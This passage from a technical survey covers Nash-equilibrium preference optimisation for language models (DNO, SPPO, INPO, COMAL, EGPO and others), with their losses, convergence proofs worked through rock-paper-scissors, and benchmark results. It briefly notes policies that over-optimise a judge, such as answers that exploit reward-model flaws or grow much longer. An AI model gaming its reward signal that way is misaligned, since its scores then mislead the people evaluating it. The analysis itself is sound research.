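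These runs kept the weight constant, whereas the theorem sets it to 2/(t + 2) in round t, which is 67% in the first round, 17% in the tenth and 2% in the hundredth. A constant weight m slightly changes where training ends. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the mixture formed from the final policy, rather than the policy itself, is then the Nash policy of a game with penalty τ/(1 − m), which is a third stronger than τ at m = 0.25.

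Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose weights were a moving average of the policy's past weights. They tested two versions, which won 44.5% and 36.2% of comparisons against plain self-play.

### Online IPO

IPO was designed for a fixed dataset. If a policy μ wrote the responses, IPO's exact optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ μ | x) / τ )

Calandriello and colleagues replaced μ with the current policy. Their method, online IPO, samples two responses, uses a preference model to compare them, updates the policy with IPO's squared loss, and repeats. OAIF with the IPO loss is the same procedure with a prompted language model as the judge.

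The optimum moves as the policy changes. Training can settle only at a policy that satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ π | x) / τ )

This policy is the best response to itself in the penalised game, so it is the Nash policy. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's average gradient points in the same direction as the self-play policy gradient. Training with a loss designed for supervised learning therefore becomes self-play when the model keeps generating its own data. Each update uses both responses in the pair, which can make the gradient less noisy than one that changes only the probability of y.

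Online DPO does not have this property, even though it differs only in the loss. Suppose there are two responses, people prefer the first 70% of the time, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. The penalised Nash policy gives the first response 55% at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.1. At the same values of β, DPO gives it 70% and 99.98%. With two responses, the two solutions are the same only when people prefer each response equally often. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy that solves the RLHF objective is a stable point of online DPO.

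Calandriello and colleagues also introduced IPO-MD, which combines IPO's loss with samples from Nash-MD's mixture. It can settle at the same policies as Nash-MD with the same weight, although their gradients differ during training. In their summarisation tests, IPO-MD and online IPO were statistically indistinguishable.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Online IPO draws new samples for every update. Rosset and colleagues wanted a method that could instead sample a large batch, train on it and repeat. Their method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), turns each round into a classification problem.

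Taking the logarithm of the exact update for two responses and subtracting one from the other removes Z_t(x):

(1/η) · [ log( π_(t+1)(y₁|x) / π_t(y₁|x) ) − log( π_(t+1)(y₂|x) / π_t(y₂|x) ) ] = w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂)

The left side is DPO's margin with β = 1/η and the previous model as the reference. Writing m for the margin of the policy in training, DNO minimises the cross-entropy loss

L_DNO = −q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m), where q = σ( w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂) )

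The loss is lowest when m equals the difference in win rates. DPO is the special case where q = 1. The exact solution is the same for pairs from any source, but the amount of data needed to find it depends on the source. Rosset and colleagues' error bound for one round is lower when the responses are close to those that the current or next policy would write.

In theory, the target q is at most σ(1), about 0.73, even when one response always wins and the other always loses, because their win rates can differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues raise this limit by multiplying the win rates and 1/η by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged. With a constant of 10, a β of 0.01 becomes 0.1, and a difference of 0.5 between win rates gives a target of 0.993. A difference of 0.1 still gives only 0.73, and a larger constant weakens the error bound. They therefore train only on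 pairs with a large difference in win rate and treat the target as 1.

Their practical version trains a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, each on about 20,000 new prompts from UltraFeedback:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo's answer joins them as the sixth.
2. GPT-4-Turbo sees the answers side by side and gives each a score of up to six points. A simple filter automatically rejects answers that repeat themselves.
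3. An answer must score 5 or 6 to be the chosen one. The rejected answer must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the model in training wrote the chosen answer.
4. DPO trains the next model for at most one pass over the new pairs, with the previous model as the reference. The training set also includes some pairs from earlier rounds, to keep old faults from returning.

GPT-4-Turbo is both teacher and judge, and its role as teacher shrinks during training. In the first batch, its answer was preferred in 30,700 pairs and lost to the model's own answer in 4,200. By the third batch, those figures were 7,100 and 32,400.

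Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is a version of iterated DPO, and say that a "meticulously designed" version could approach the Nash equilibrium. The claim is plausible, but simplifying the method removes much of the support for it. With every label set to 1, the margin no longer has the finite target that the exact loss gives it, so the size of the update depends on when training stops. Because GPT-4-Turbo scores each answer, its labels also cannot form a cycle among the answers to a prompt.

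### SPPO: a target for each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit the exact update one response at a time. Despite the similar name, their method, SPPO, was developed independently of SPO. The logarithm of the update for a single response is

log( π_(t+1)(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) = η · w_t(y) − log Z_t(x)

Subtracting two responses would cancel the last term, but SPPO approximates it with η/2 instead. The loss is then

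L_SPPO = [ log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η · ( ŵ(y) − ½ ) ]²

where ŵ(y) is the win rate estimated from a few samples. A response that wins exactly half its comparisons should keep its probability, one that wins more should become more probable, and one that wins less should become less so.

The four answers about the blue sky had scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring answer, and an answer compared with itself counts as a tie, the best answer wins 87.5% of the time and the others win 62.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%. With η = 10, their log-probabilities should change by +3.75, +1.25, −1.25 and −3.75 nats.

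DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. SPPO fixes this weakness by giving each response its own target. If one response always beats the other and η = 10, the targets are changes of +5 and −5 nats. Lowering the winner's log-probability by 5 nats and the loser's by 15 produces the same gap, and so the same DPO loss, but a large SPPO loss.

In the experiments, the current model writes five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compares them all to estimate their win rates. Training uses only the best and worst answers, to match earlier work on iterated DPO. Estimating the win rates from just those two gave similar benchmark scores by the third round.

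The step size is a much bigger departure from theory. Wu and colleagues prove convergence with η proportional to 1/√T, but train with η = 1,000. An answer with a win rate of 60% then has a target of +100 nats, which would make it about 10⁴³ times as probable. The approximation of log Z_t(x) also becomes inaccurate. In the ice example, it gives 5 at η = 10, where the exact value is 5.04, but 500 at η = 1,000, where the exact value is 540.

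With targets this far away, a change of a few nats in the log-ratio barely alters the distance to the target, so it has little effect on the gradient. Training is then close to a policy gradient that uses the win rate minus one half as its reward, with almost no KL penalty. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient. In practice, the low learning rate and the single pass over each batch must be the main things keeping the model close to its predecessor.

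### INPO: binary labels in place of win rates

Comparing all the sampled answers with one another is expensive, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates altogether. Their method, INPO, aims at the penalised game, and its exact update is

π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y|x)^(ητ) · exp( η · w_t(y) )

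This is online mirror descent. It starts from the same mixture as Nash-MD but plays against the current policy, so it doesn't need to sample from the mixture. Staying close to π_t keeps the updates stable, and staying close to π_ref limits over-optimisation of the judge.

For a pair in which y_c beat y_r, define

h = log( π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x) ) − ητ · log( π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) − (1 − ητ) · log( π_t(y_c|x) / π_t(y_r|x) )

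The exact update would make h equal to η times the difference between the two win rates. INPO replaces this unknown difference with one half:

L_INPO = ( h − η/2 )²

This works because the binary labels average out to the true win rate. Suppose a response beats 60% of what the current policy writes. In 100 comparisons, the loss pulls the response's log-ratio up by η/2 in 60 cases and down by η/2 in 40. The average pull is 0.1η, which is η times the win rate minus one half. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss with binary labels and the loss with true win rates differ only by a constant, so the same policy minimizes both.

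The INPO loss reduces to the IPO loss when η = 1/τ, because the current policy drops out of h and the target becomes 1/(2τ). At this η, training to the optimum on each batch would jump to the best response to the current policy, a greedy strategy that Zhang and colleagues describe as unstable. Online IPO avoids the jump by resampling after every update. INPO can train longer on each batch because a smaller η keeps the next policy near π_t.

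The proof assumes that both responses are independent samples from π_t, but the experiments select them differently. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a knockout tournament finds the best and worst in 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Training uses the pair only if the best answer also wins a direct comparison with the worst. The labels no longer average out, because a strong answer enters the dataset almost only as a winner. The loss then has the same target gap of η/2 whether the best answer is far better than the worst or only slightly better. This may still train the model well, but the proof no longer shows that training follows the exact update.

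### Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent cannot represent varied annotators and criteria. Their method, MNPO, is designed for a game with n players. Each player starts from a geometric average of its n − 1 opponents and scores responses by their average win rate:

π_i^(t+1)(y|x) ∝ ( Π_j π_j^(t)(y|x) )^(1/(n−1)) · exp( η · average over j of P(y ≻ π_j^(t) | x) )

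The product and the average run over the other players. An average win rate against several opponents equals the win rate against one opponent picked at random. If all the players start with the same policy, they stay the same, and the rule reduces to the two-player update. MNPO's stated objective and Cai and Zheng's multiplayer game both define a win as beating all the opponents' answers at once, which is a different aim from a high average win rate. An answer could win half its comparisons with each of two opponents without ever beating both at once.

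In practice, MNPO gets different opponents by using the model's own earlier versions. With λ_j as the weight on the version from j rounds ago, it trains the policy so that

log( π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x) ) − Σ_j λ_j · log( π_(t−j)(y_c|x) / π_(t−j)(y_r|x) )

approaches a chosen target. DPO, SPIN, SPPO and INPO all appear as special cases in the paper, with different choices of earlier versions, weights, targets and measures of distance. By this count INPO has three players, because its loss contains both the current policy and the reference.

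But the earlier versions act as reference policies more than as opponents. The current model writes all the responses compared in each round, so the labels estimate win rates against the current policy, not against the whole group. Mixing several references may well make training steadier, as Wu and colleagues argue, but that benefit would not be evidence for the multiplayer game.

### What the implementations have in common

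The table describes the methods as their developers ran them, which for DNO and MNPO differs considerably from the exact updates.

| Method | Opponent | Loss | Judge | Reference policy in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | Reinforcement learning on the share of wins | Preference function for simulated tasks | None in the game itself |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and starting policies | Policy gradient | Learned preference model | Starting model |
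| Online IPO | Current policy | Squared, on the gap within a pair | Learned preference model | Starting model |
| DNO | Current policy and GPT-4-Turbo | DPO, on pairs with a large score difference | GPT-4-Turbo, giving scores | Previous round's model |
| SPPO | Current policy | Squared, on each response | PairRM | Previous round's model |
| INPO | Current policy | Squared, on the gap within a pair | Reward model or preference model | Previous round's model and starting model |
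| MNPO | Current policy | Distance from a target gap within a pair | ArmoRM, a reward model | Several earlier models |

Several of these judges give each answer a score, so they cannot represent the cyclic preferences that motivated the Nash policy. When the judge always picks the higher-scoring answer, an answer's win rate is the share of the current policy's answers that score lower, and without a penalty the game has the same solution as reward maximisation.

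Using ranks still changes the training signal, because an answer that gets an enormous score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model counts for no more than one that narrowly beats the rest. However, using ranks does not correct the reward model when it ranks answers in the wrong order.

Even this difference disappears when answers can be checked. Suppose a share p of the sampled solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, correct solutions beat incorrect ones, and all other comparisons are ties, which count as half a win. A correct solution then has a win rate of 1 − p/2, which is (1 − p)/2 above one half. An incorrect solution has a win rate of (1 − p)/2, which is p/2 below one half. The form of GRPO that only subtracts the group average from each reward gives the two kinds of solution advantages of 1 − p and −p. Subtracting one half from the win rate gives half of GRPO's advantage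 in both cases, so the two rewards differ only in scale on these tasks.

Like online DPO, these training rules also have difficulty with good responses that the policy rarely writes. To address this, Nan and colleagues propose ENPO (exploratory Nash preference optimization), which adds a term similar to supervised fine-tuning and trains an adversarial policy to explore. A simpler version, DENPO, is designed for fine-tuning language models.

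## Whether self-play converges

When preferences form a cycle, self-play can keep circling the Nash policy without reaching it, even if every new model beats the one before. For the simplest methods, theory guarantees only that the average of all the models trained approaches the Nash policy, but developers deploy the last model.

### The average model and the last model

The average policy gives each response the mean of its probabilities under every model trained so far. To sample from it, a developer would have to keep all the models and pick one at random to answer each prompt. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) wrote in *COMAL* that they knew of nobody who had done this with language models.

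Averaging the models' weights requires only one network, but it produces a different policy from the average of their policies, because a network's probabilities do not change in proportion to its weights. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation runs, two weight-averaged models won 46.4% and 48.8% of comparisons with plain self-play. Deployment therefore requires last-iterate convergence, in which the latest policy approaches the equilibrium.

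### Rock–paper–scissors by hand

Rock–paper–scissors is the simplest preference cycle, and its Nash policy plays each move a third of the time. Suppose the current policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Counting a tie as half a win, the moves have these win rates against it:

- rock: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.45
- paper: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.65
- scissors: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.40

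The exponential update with η = 1 multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.45, e^0.65 and e^0.40. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the policy (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). The KL divergence of the equilibrium from the policy rises from 0.070 to 0.075, so the policy is further from the equilibrium than before. Repeating the update gives the following path.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Divergence | Best opponent's win rate |
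|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.070 | 65% |
| 6 | 23% | 56% | 21% | 0.107 | 67% |
| 12 | 13% | 32% | 55% | 0.159 | 61% |
| 18 | 41% | 9% | 50% | 0.222 | 70% |
| 24 | 69% | 19% | 11% | 0.301 | 79% |
| Average of the first 24 policies | 34% | 31% | 35% | 0.002 | 52% |

The policy completes a cycle in about 24 rounds and ends much further out than it started, while its average is already close to one third each.

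The outward drift would occur with other numbers too. The equilibrium wins exactly half its games against any policy, so the divergence changes by log Z − η/2 each round, where Z is the factor that rescales the probabilities. Z is the average of exp(η·w) over the policy's own moves, where w is each move's win rate against the policy and averages one half. Because the exponential function is convex, log Z is at least η/2, with equality only when all three win rates are the same. The divergence therefore rises in every round that starts away from the equilibrium.

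A smaller step size η slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. The policy's distance from the equilibrium grows by an amount roughly proportional to η² per round, and a full circle takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/η, so the drift per circle is roughly proportional to η. The average policy does well because deviations in different directions largely cancel. In general, with a step size proportional to 1/√T over T rounds, the average policy's shortfall from the equilibrium falls as 1/√T.

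The updates spiral only if the preferences contain a cycle. If one answer beats all the others, the same updates converge to that answer, provided the steps are small enough.

### A penalty that pulls the policy inwards

Nash-MD's KL penalty can stop the spiral. In the same game, with a penalty strength of τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that plays each move equally often, mixing the policy with the reference gives (0.483, 0.305, 0.212). The update against this mixture gives (0.459, 0.348, 0.193), and the divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.061.

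Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

where π*_τ is the Nash policy of the penalised game. The first term on the right is the pull of the penalty, and the second allows for overshooting. With a constant step, the bound never falls below 2η/τ. With steps that shrink as 2/(τ(t+2)), it becomes

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1))

This bound applies to the last model and doesn't depend on the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. Some earlier bounds do, which makes them nearly useless for language models. But guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 still takes about 8,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01.

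Self-play can also converge without the mixed opponent. Liu and colleagues show that INPO's target update, which plays against the current policy, converges in the penalised game if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). The divergence then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round (linear convergence). At the largest permitted η, the bound on the divergence halves about every 70 rounds for τ = 0.1 and about every 7,000 for τ = 0.01.

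Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, add a penalty of the developer's choice to SPPO's loss and prove last-iterate convergence to the corresponding penalised equilibrium. They compare reverse KL, the usual penalty, with forward KL, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses. Reverse KL discourages responses that the reference rarely produces, while forward KL discourages the policy from abandoning responses that the reference often produces.

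In tests on Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, forward KL shortened the answers and reverse KL raised the raw win rate. Combining the two worked best for Mistral. With tuned penalties, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from SPPO's 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral and from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama, but only from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model.

These gains are good evidence for keeping a penalty, but they provide little evidence about convergence. Tang and colleagues motivate the penalty as protection against errors in the small preference model that labels the pairs. Their proof also requires the step size η to be no larger than the penalty's strength, which would be hard to satisfy with SPPO's step size of 1,000.

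### Moving the reference policy

With a penalty, training converges to the equilibrium of a different game. In rock–paper–scissors with an equal-thirds reference, the penalty doesn't change the equilibrium, because the reference is already the equilibrium of the original game. If the reference is instead (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and τ = 0.1, the penalised Nash policy is about (0.326, 0.386, 0.288), and an opponent that always plays scissors beats it 53% of the time. A smaller τ reduces the error but slows convergence.

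COMAL avoids this trade-off by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference, and repeating. In the example, the first solution reduces the divergence from 0.070 to 0.007, and the second brings it below 0.001. The penalised solution π_(t+1) satisfies

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_(t+1)) / τ )

and taking logarithms gives

KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − (1/τ) · [ P(π* ≻ π_(t+1)) − ½ ] − KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

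Here π* is a Nash policy of the original game. Its win rate is at least one half against any policy, so the bracket cannot be negative, and the divergence falls whenever the policy changes. Unlike the plain update, this one uses win rates against the new policy rather than the old one. In rock–paper–scissors, the plain update responds to the opponent's previous mixture, which has since changed.

Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL's last model converges to a Nash policy of the original game for any τ above zero. They assume that COMAL solves each penalised game exactly, and that some Nash policy gives positive probability to everything the starting model could write. The second assumption rules out the simple case in which one answer beats all the others.

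*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result with MPO, a method whose reference policy acts as a "magnet". MPO converges linearly within each penalised game, but the theorem gives no rate for the whole sequence. Because it is hard to tell when a language model has reached a penalised equilibrium, MPO replaces both the reference and the opponent with the current policy after a set number of updates, so it stores only one extra model.

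### Looking one step ahead

Solving a whole penalised game before each change to the reference policy takes a lot of computation. Extragradient methods approximate this procedure with two updates. The first is a trial step that predicts where the policy is heading. The second starts again from the original policy but uses win rates against the trial policy. The version for probabilities belongs to the mirror-prox family.

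In the worked example, the trial step is the plain update, which gives (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). Against that policy, rock, paper and scissors have win rates of 0.417, 0.647 and 0.437. Updating the original policy (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) with these win rates gives (0.462, 0.349, 0.189). The divergence falls to 0.065, whereas the plain update raised it to 0.075.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) combines this look-ahead with a KL penalty. With exact updates, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium after T rounds is at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value. Random errors in the estimated win rates don't change this rate, but they add a fixed amount to this bound, proportional to their variance divided by τ. With a small enough τ and a uniform reference policy, the last model also comes within ε of the unpenalised equilibrium in about 1/ε rounds.

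The conditions make these rates much less useful for text. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. For three responses and τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.14. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token answers, so the largest permitted step size is effectively zero. A uniform reference policy would also generate almost nothing but gibberish.

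Optimistic methods avoid the trial step by extrapolating from the previous round. They usually replace the current win rates w_t with 2w_t − w_(t−1), assuming that the latest change will continue. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last policy then converges linearly to the original equilibrium after an initial phase, without any penalty. This result too requires a Nash policy that gives every response some probability. The proof greatly improves on earlier estimates of the time needed by showing that responses that have become exponentially rare recover at an exponential rate.

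| Method | What converges | Equilibrium | Guaranteed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential update | Average | Original game | 1/√T |
| Nash-MD | Last model | Penalised game | 8/(τ²(T+1)) |
| COMAL | Last model | Original game | No rate |
| MPO | Last model | Original game | No overall rate |
| EGPO | Last model | Penalised game, or original to within ε | Linear, or about 1/ε rounds |
| Optimistic update | Last model | Original game | Linear after an initial phase |

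### Inexact updates and neural networks

The guarantees in the table treat a policy as a list with a separate, adjustable probability for every response. In a neural network, changing one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others, and some target policies may be impossible to represent. Training also stops well before reaching each round's exact target. Zhou and colleagues point out that these errors can accumulate over rounds, so they rewrite EGPO to make each of its two updates a single gradient step on an IPO-type loss. INPO's last-iterate proof also assumes that the policy stays close to the reference throughout training, which nobody has verified.

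Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse gradient training of a policy with shared parameters. They start with self-play policy gradients, which are equivalent to online IPO, and their proof of last-iterate convergence requires a strong enough penalty. Each gradient step changes the opponent as well as the policy, so under a weak penalty the target can move faster than the policy approaches it. They leave open whether training itself needs the strong penalty or only the proof does.

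To fix this, they add a second penalty for moving away from a slowly changing copy of the policy. This strengthens the penalty at each stage without changing the final equilibrium and removes the condition from the proof. The practical version, Nash Prox, updates the copy as a moving average of the policy's weights.

The proof still assumes that the gradient is a reliable measure of how far the policy is from equilibrium. The final error includes a term for whatever the network cannot represent, and the batches must grow during training to control noise. For policies that depend on the prompt, the general bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε raises the bound about 16-fold.

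### A preference model that changes

Most convergence proofs also assume one fixed preference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, let it vary over time. Their preference model adds a transitive score, which ranks answers as a reward model does, to a cyclic score that depends on both answers. Their training method, DSPPO, starts with the ranking and gradually brings in the cycles:

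s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · s_transitive + (1 − λ/√t) · s_cyclic

At λ = 1, the first round gives the transitive score a weight of 2 and the cyclic score a weight of 0. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42.

Under the theorem, the average policy approaches the Nash policy of the final preference model at a rate of 1/√T, provided the preference model's average error also falls at that rate. The theorem does not cover the last policy or a population whose opinions keep changing. The main experiments compare three rounds, after which the cyclic score still has less than half its final weight. DSPPO reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a preference model built on Gemma-2B, 1.75 points more than SPPO with the same preference model held fixed. With a preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed version did slightly better in the second round on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.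 The schedule may help as a curriculum, but these results do not show that it brings the policy nearer to an equilibrium.

### When every comparison has a cost

Convergence is a computational problem when the preference model is known, but when comparisons have to come from people, the learner must also choose which ones to collect. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO's own samples almost never contain the information it needs to find the equilibrium. In this game, at a penalty strength of 0.01, with probability at least 90%, every policy INPO produces stays far from the equilibrium until it has collected about 1.8 billion samples.

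The proposed remedy, ENPO, uses an exploring policy to look for responses on which preferences are most uncertain given the comparisons so far. ENPO samples from both this policy and earlier ones, and estimates each response's win rate against the current policy. The supervised term keeps the next policy close to the current one so that exploration does not destabilise training.

Total regret then grows roughly as √T, without the exponential dependence on the penalty. The analysis assumes a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly every update leading to it. It also requires about t³ comparisons in round t, or about 26 million over 100 rounds. ENPO returns either a random mixture of its policies or the one closest to equilibrium, so this result doesn't establish last-iterate convergence either. Finding the closest policy would require a way to measure each policy's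 distance from equilibrium.

Nan and colleagues tested the simplified version, DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three training runs per setting. At the default step size, INPO scored slightly higher than DENPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (45.8% to 44.3%). With steps eight times as large, INPO fell to 26.8%, below the untrained model's 28.6%, while DENPO rose to 47.9%, so DENPO tolerates larger steps. However, the labels came from a reward model, so preference cycles cannot explain INPO's drop.

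### Small games and language models

Researchers have observed the spiral directly only in small games. Liu and colleagues tested a game with three answers, in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The Nash policy chooses a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterated DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave one answer, while iterated IPO and SPPO cycled. INPO settled at a policy different from the Nash policy, as expected for a penalised game, and COMAL reached the Nash policy.

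Zhou and colleagues ran exact updates in other small games. EGPO's distance from equilibrium fell steadily to the limit of numerical precision, while Nash-MD with a constant step levelled off before reaching that limit, which is consistent with its bound. EGPO's look-ahead step helped most at a penalty strength of τ = 0.01. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well as EGPO.

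Tiapkin and colleagues trained neural-network policies in a synthetic game and found that EGPO's two-step update was not enough to stabilise training. Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium, and online DPO diverged.

Language-model experiments measure win rates, which can rise whether or not the policy is approaching an equilibrium. In the longest run, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for 42 rounds, or seven passes over the UltraFeedback prompts. Iterated IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind as its answers grew much longer, which looks more like over-optimisation of the judge than a cycle. INPO began to decline after five passes, while COMAL, which moved its reference policy after two, kept improving until the sixth. COMAL's best model won 51.3% of comparisons with INPO's best, but with about 800 test prompts the standard error is nearly two points. COMAL also switched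 to smaller steps when it moved the reference, so moving the reference may not explain all of its stability.

Wang and colleagues also found that MPO did much better when they updated its reference policy during training. But updating the reference weakens the constraint on the policy, which could raise the score without affecting convergence. They tested mainly on safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, but that also makes cycles unlikely. On general benchmarks, four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average from 33.2 to only 33.9.

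EGPO's best models beat those of Nash-MD and MPO on Gemma-2-2B, although each EGPO update takes two gradient steps. MPO usually beat Nash-MD directly, despite having a lower win rate against the starting model. Zhou and colleagues describe this as evidence of non-transitive preferences, but the results do not form a cycle, because both methods beat the starting model.

Tiapkin and colleagues' results show the clearest mismatch between tests in synthetic games and tests on language models. Online DPO diverged in their synthetic game, but it beat online IPO 52.8% of the time when both were used to train Gemma-3-4B. Nash Prox beat both, with 53.4% against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations would have needed about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

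A more direct test of convergence would freeze the final model and train a new opponent to beat it. If the opponent won well over half the comparisons under the same preference model, the final model would be far from the original game's Nash policy. If it did not, that would be weaker evidence of convergence, because the opponent's training might have failed to find a winning policy.

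## Measured gains of Nash-style methods and what produces them

Nash-style training can greatly raise a model's win rate, whether or not the model ends up near an equilibrium. The cause of the gain is harder to identify because the methods differ from ordinary preference training in several ways at once. They sample new answers every round, some use a very strong judge, and DNO also trains on a stronger model's answers.

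### Headline scores

The best-known result is that DNO took the 7-billion-parameter model Orca-2.5 from 7% to 33% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, but this compares a raw win rate with a length-controlled one. Rosset and colleagues report that the raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 34.4% and the length-controlled rate from 10.8% to 33.1%.

This run took six rounds of about 100,000 prompts each. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, scored the training data, and served as both judge and opponent on the benchmark. The starting model had received only one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, and two more epochs of fine-tuning alone raised its length-controlled win rate to 15.9%. In the six-round run, the rate fell to 9.0% after the first round and jumped nine points in the fifth.

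The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Each method's developers reported their own figures.

| Method | Starting model | Judge in training | Rounds | Benchmark judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, 600,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | 6 | GPT-4-Turbo | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| DNO, 60,000 prompts | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | GPT-4-Turbo | 10.8% | 22.6% |
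| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 3 | GPT-4-Turbo | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | GPT-4-Turbo | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Preference model | 3 | GPT-4-Turbo | – | 42.6% |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | ArmoRM | 3 | GPT-5-mini | 50.2% | 57.3% |

SPPO made more than half of its gains in the first round, with 7.7 of 11.4 points for Mistral and 8.8 of 15.9 for Llama. INPO also scored 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat earlier online methods by at least 27.7% in relative terms, or at least nine points on AlpacaEval and eight on Arena-Hard. In 2026, 8-billion-parameter Llama models reached 43.7% with RSPO and 47.9% with DENPO.

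The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the starting models and judges differ. The choice of judge can greatly affect a model's score. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no further training scored 27.3% in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but 5.2% in MNPO's tests, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

Some of MNPO's other scores are also questionable measures of ability. On Arena-Hard, the trained 9-billion-parameter model scored 52.3% and GPT-5 scored 41.4%, a difference that reflects the test more than the two models. Wu and colleagues also highlight that MNPO was the only method they trained that scored above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its score of 3.3% is one problem out of 30.

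Tests that do not compare two answers directly show much smaller gains. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades each answer on a ten-point scale, six rounds of DNO raised the score from 6.88 to 6.97, and three rounds of SPPO raised Mistral's from 7.51 to 7.59. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so it could miss a real improvement, but its scores show none as large as the win rates suggest. In the shorter DNO run, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six academic benchmarks rose slightly.

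### An independent test of DNO

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt DNO from its published description and tested it on two other models. They know of no earlier independent re-implementation. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the runs date from the second half of 2024, so the models are old.

They followed DNO's practical recipe for three rounds, with about 21,000 new UltraFeedback prompts in each. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher and the judge of the training data. To save memory, they trained small adapter matrices (LoRA) instead of all the model's weights. The table shows average answer lengths in characters and length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o. The larger models, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, were not trained with DNO.

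| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, win rate | Length | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| Larger model, same family | 41.4% | 1,873 | 23.1% | 1,464 |

The gains therefore carry over to other starting models. The final Llama model nearly matched GPT-4o under this judge, winning 388 of 805 comparisons, losing 416 and tying one.

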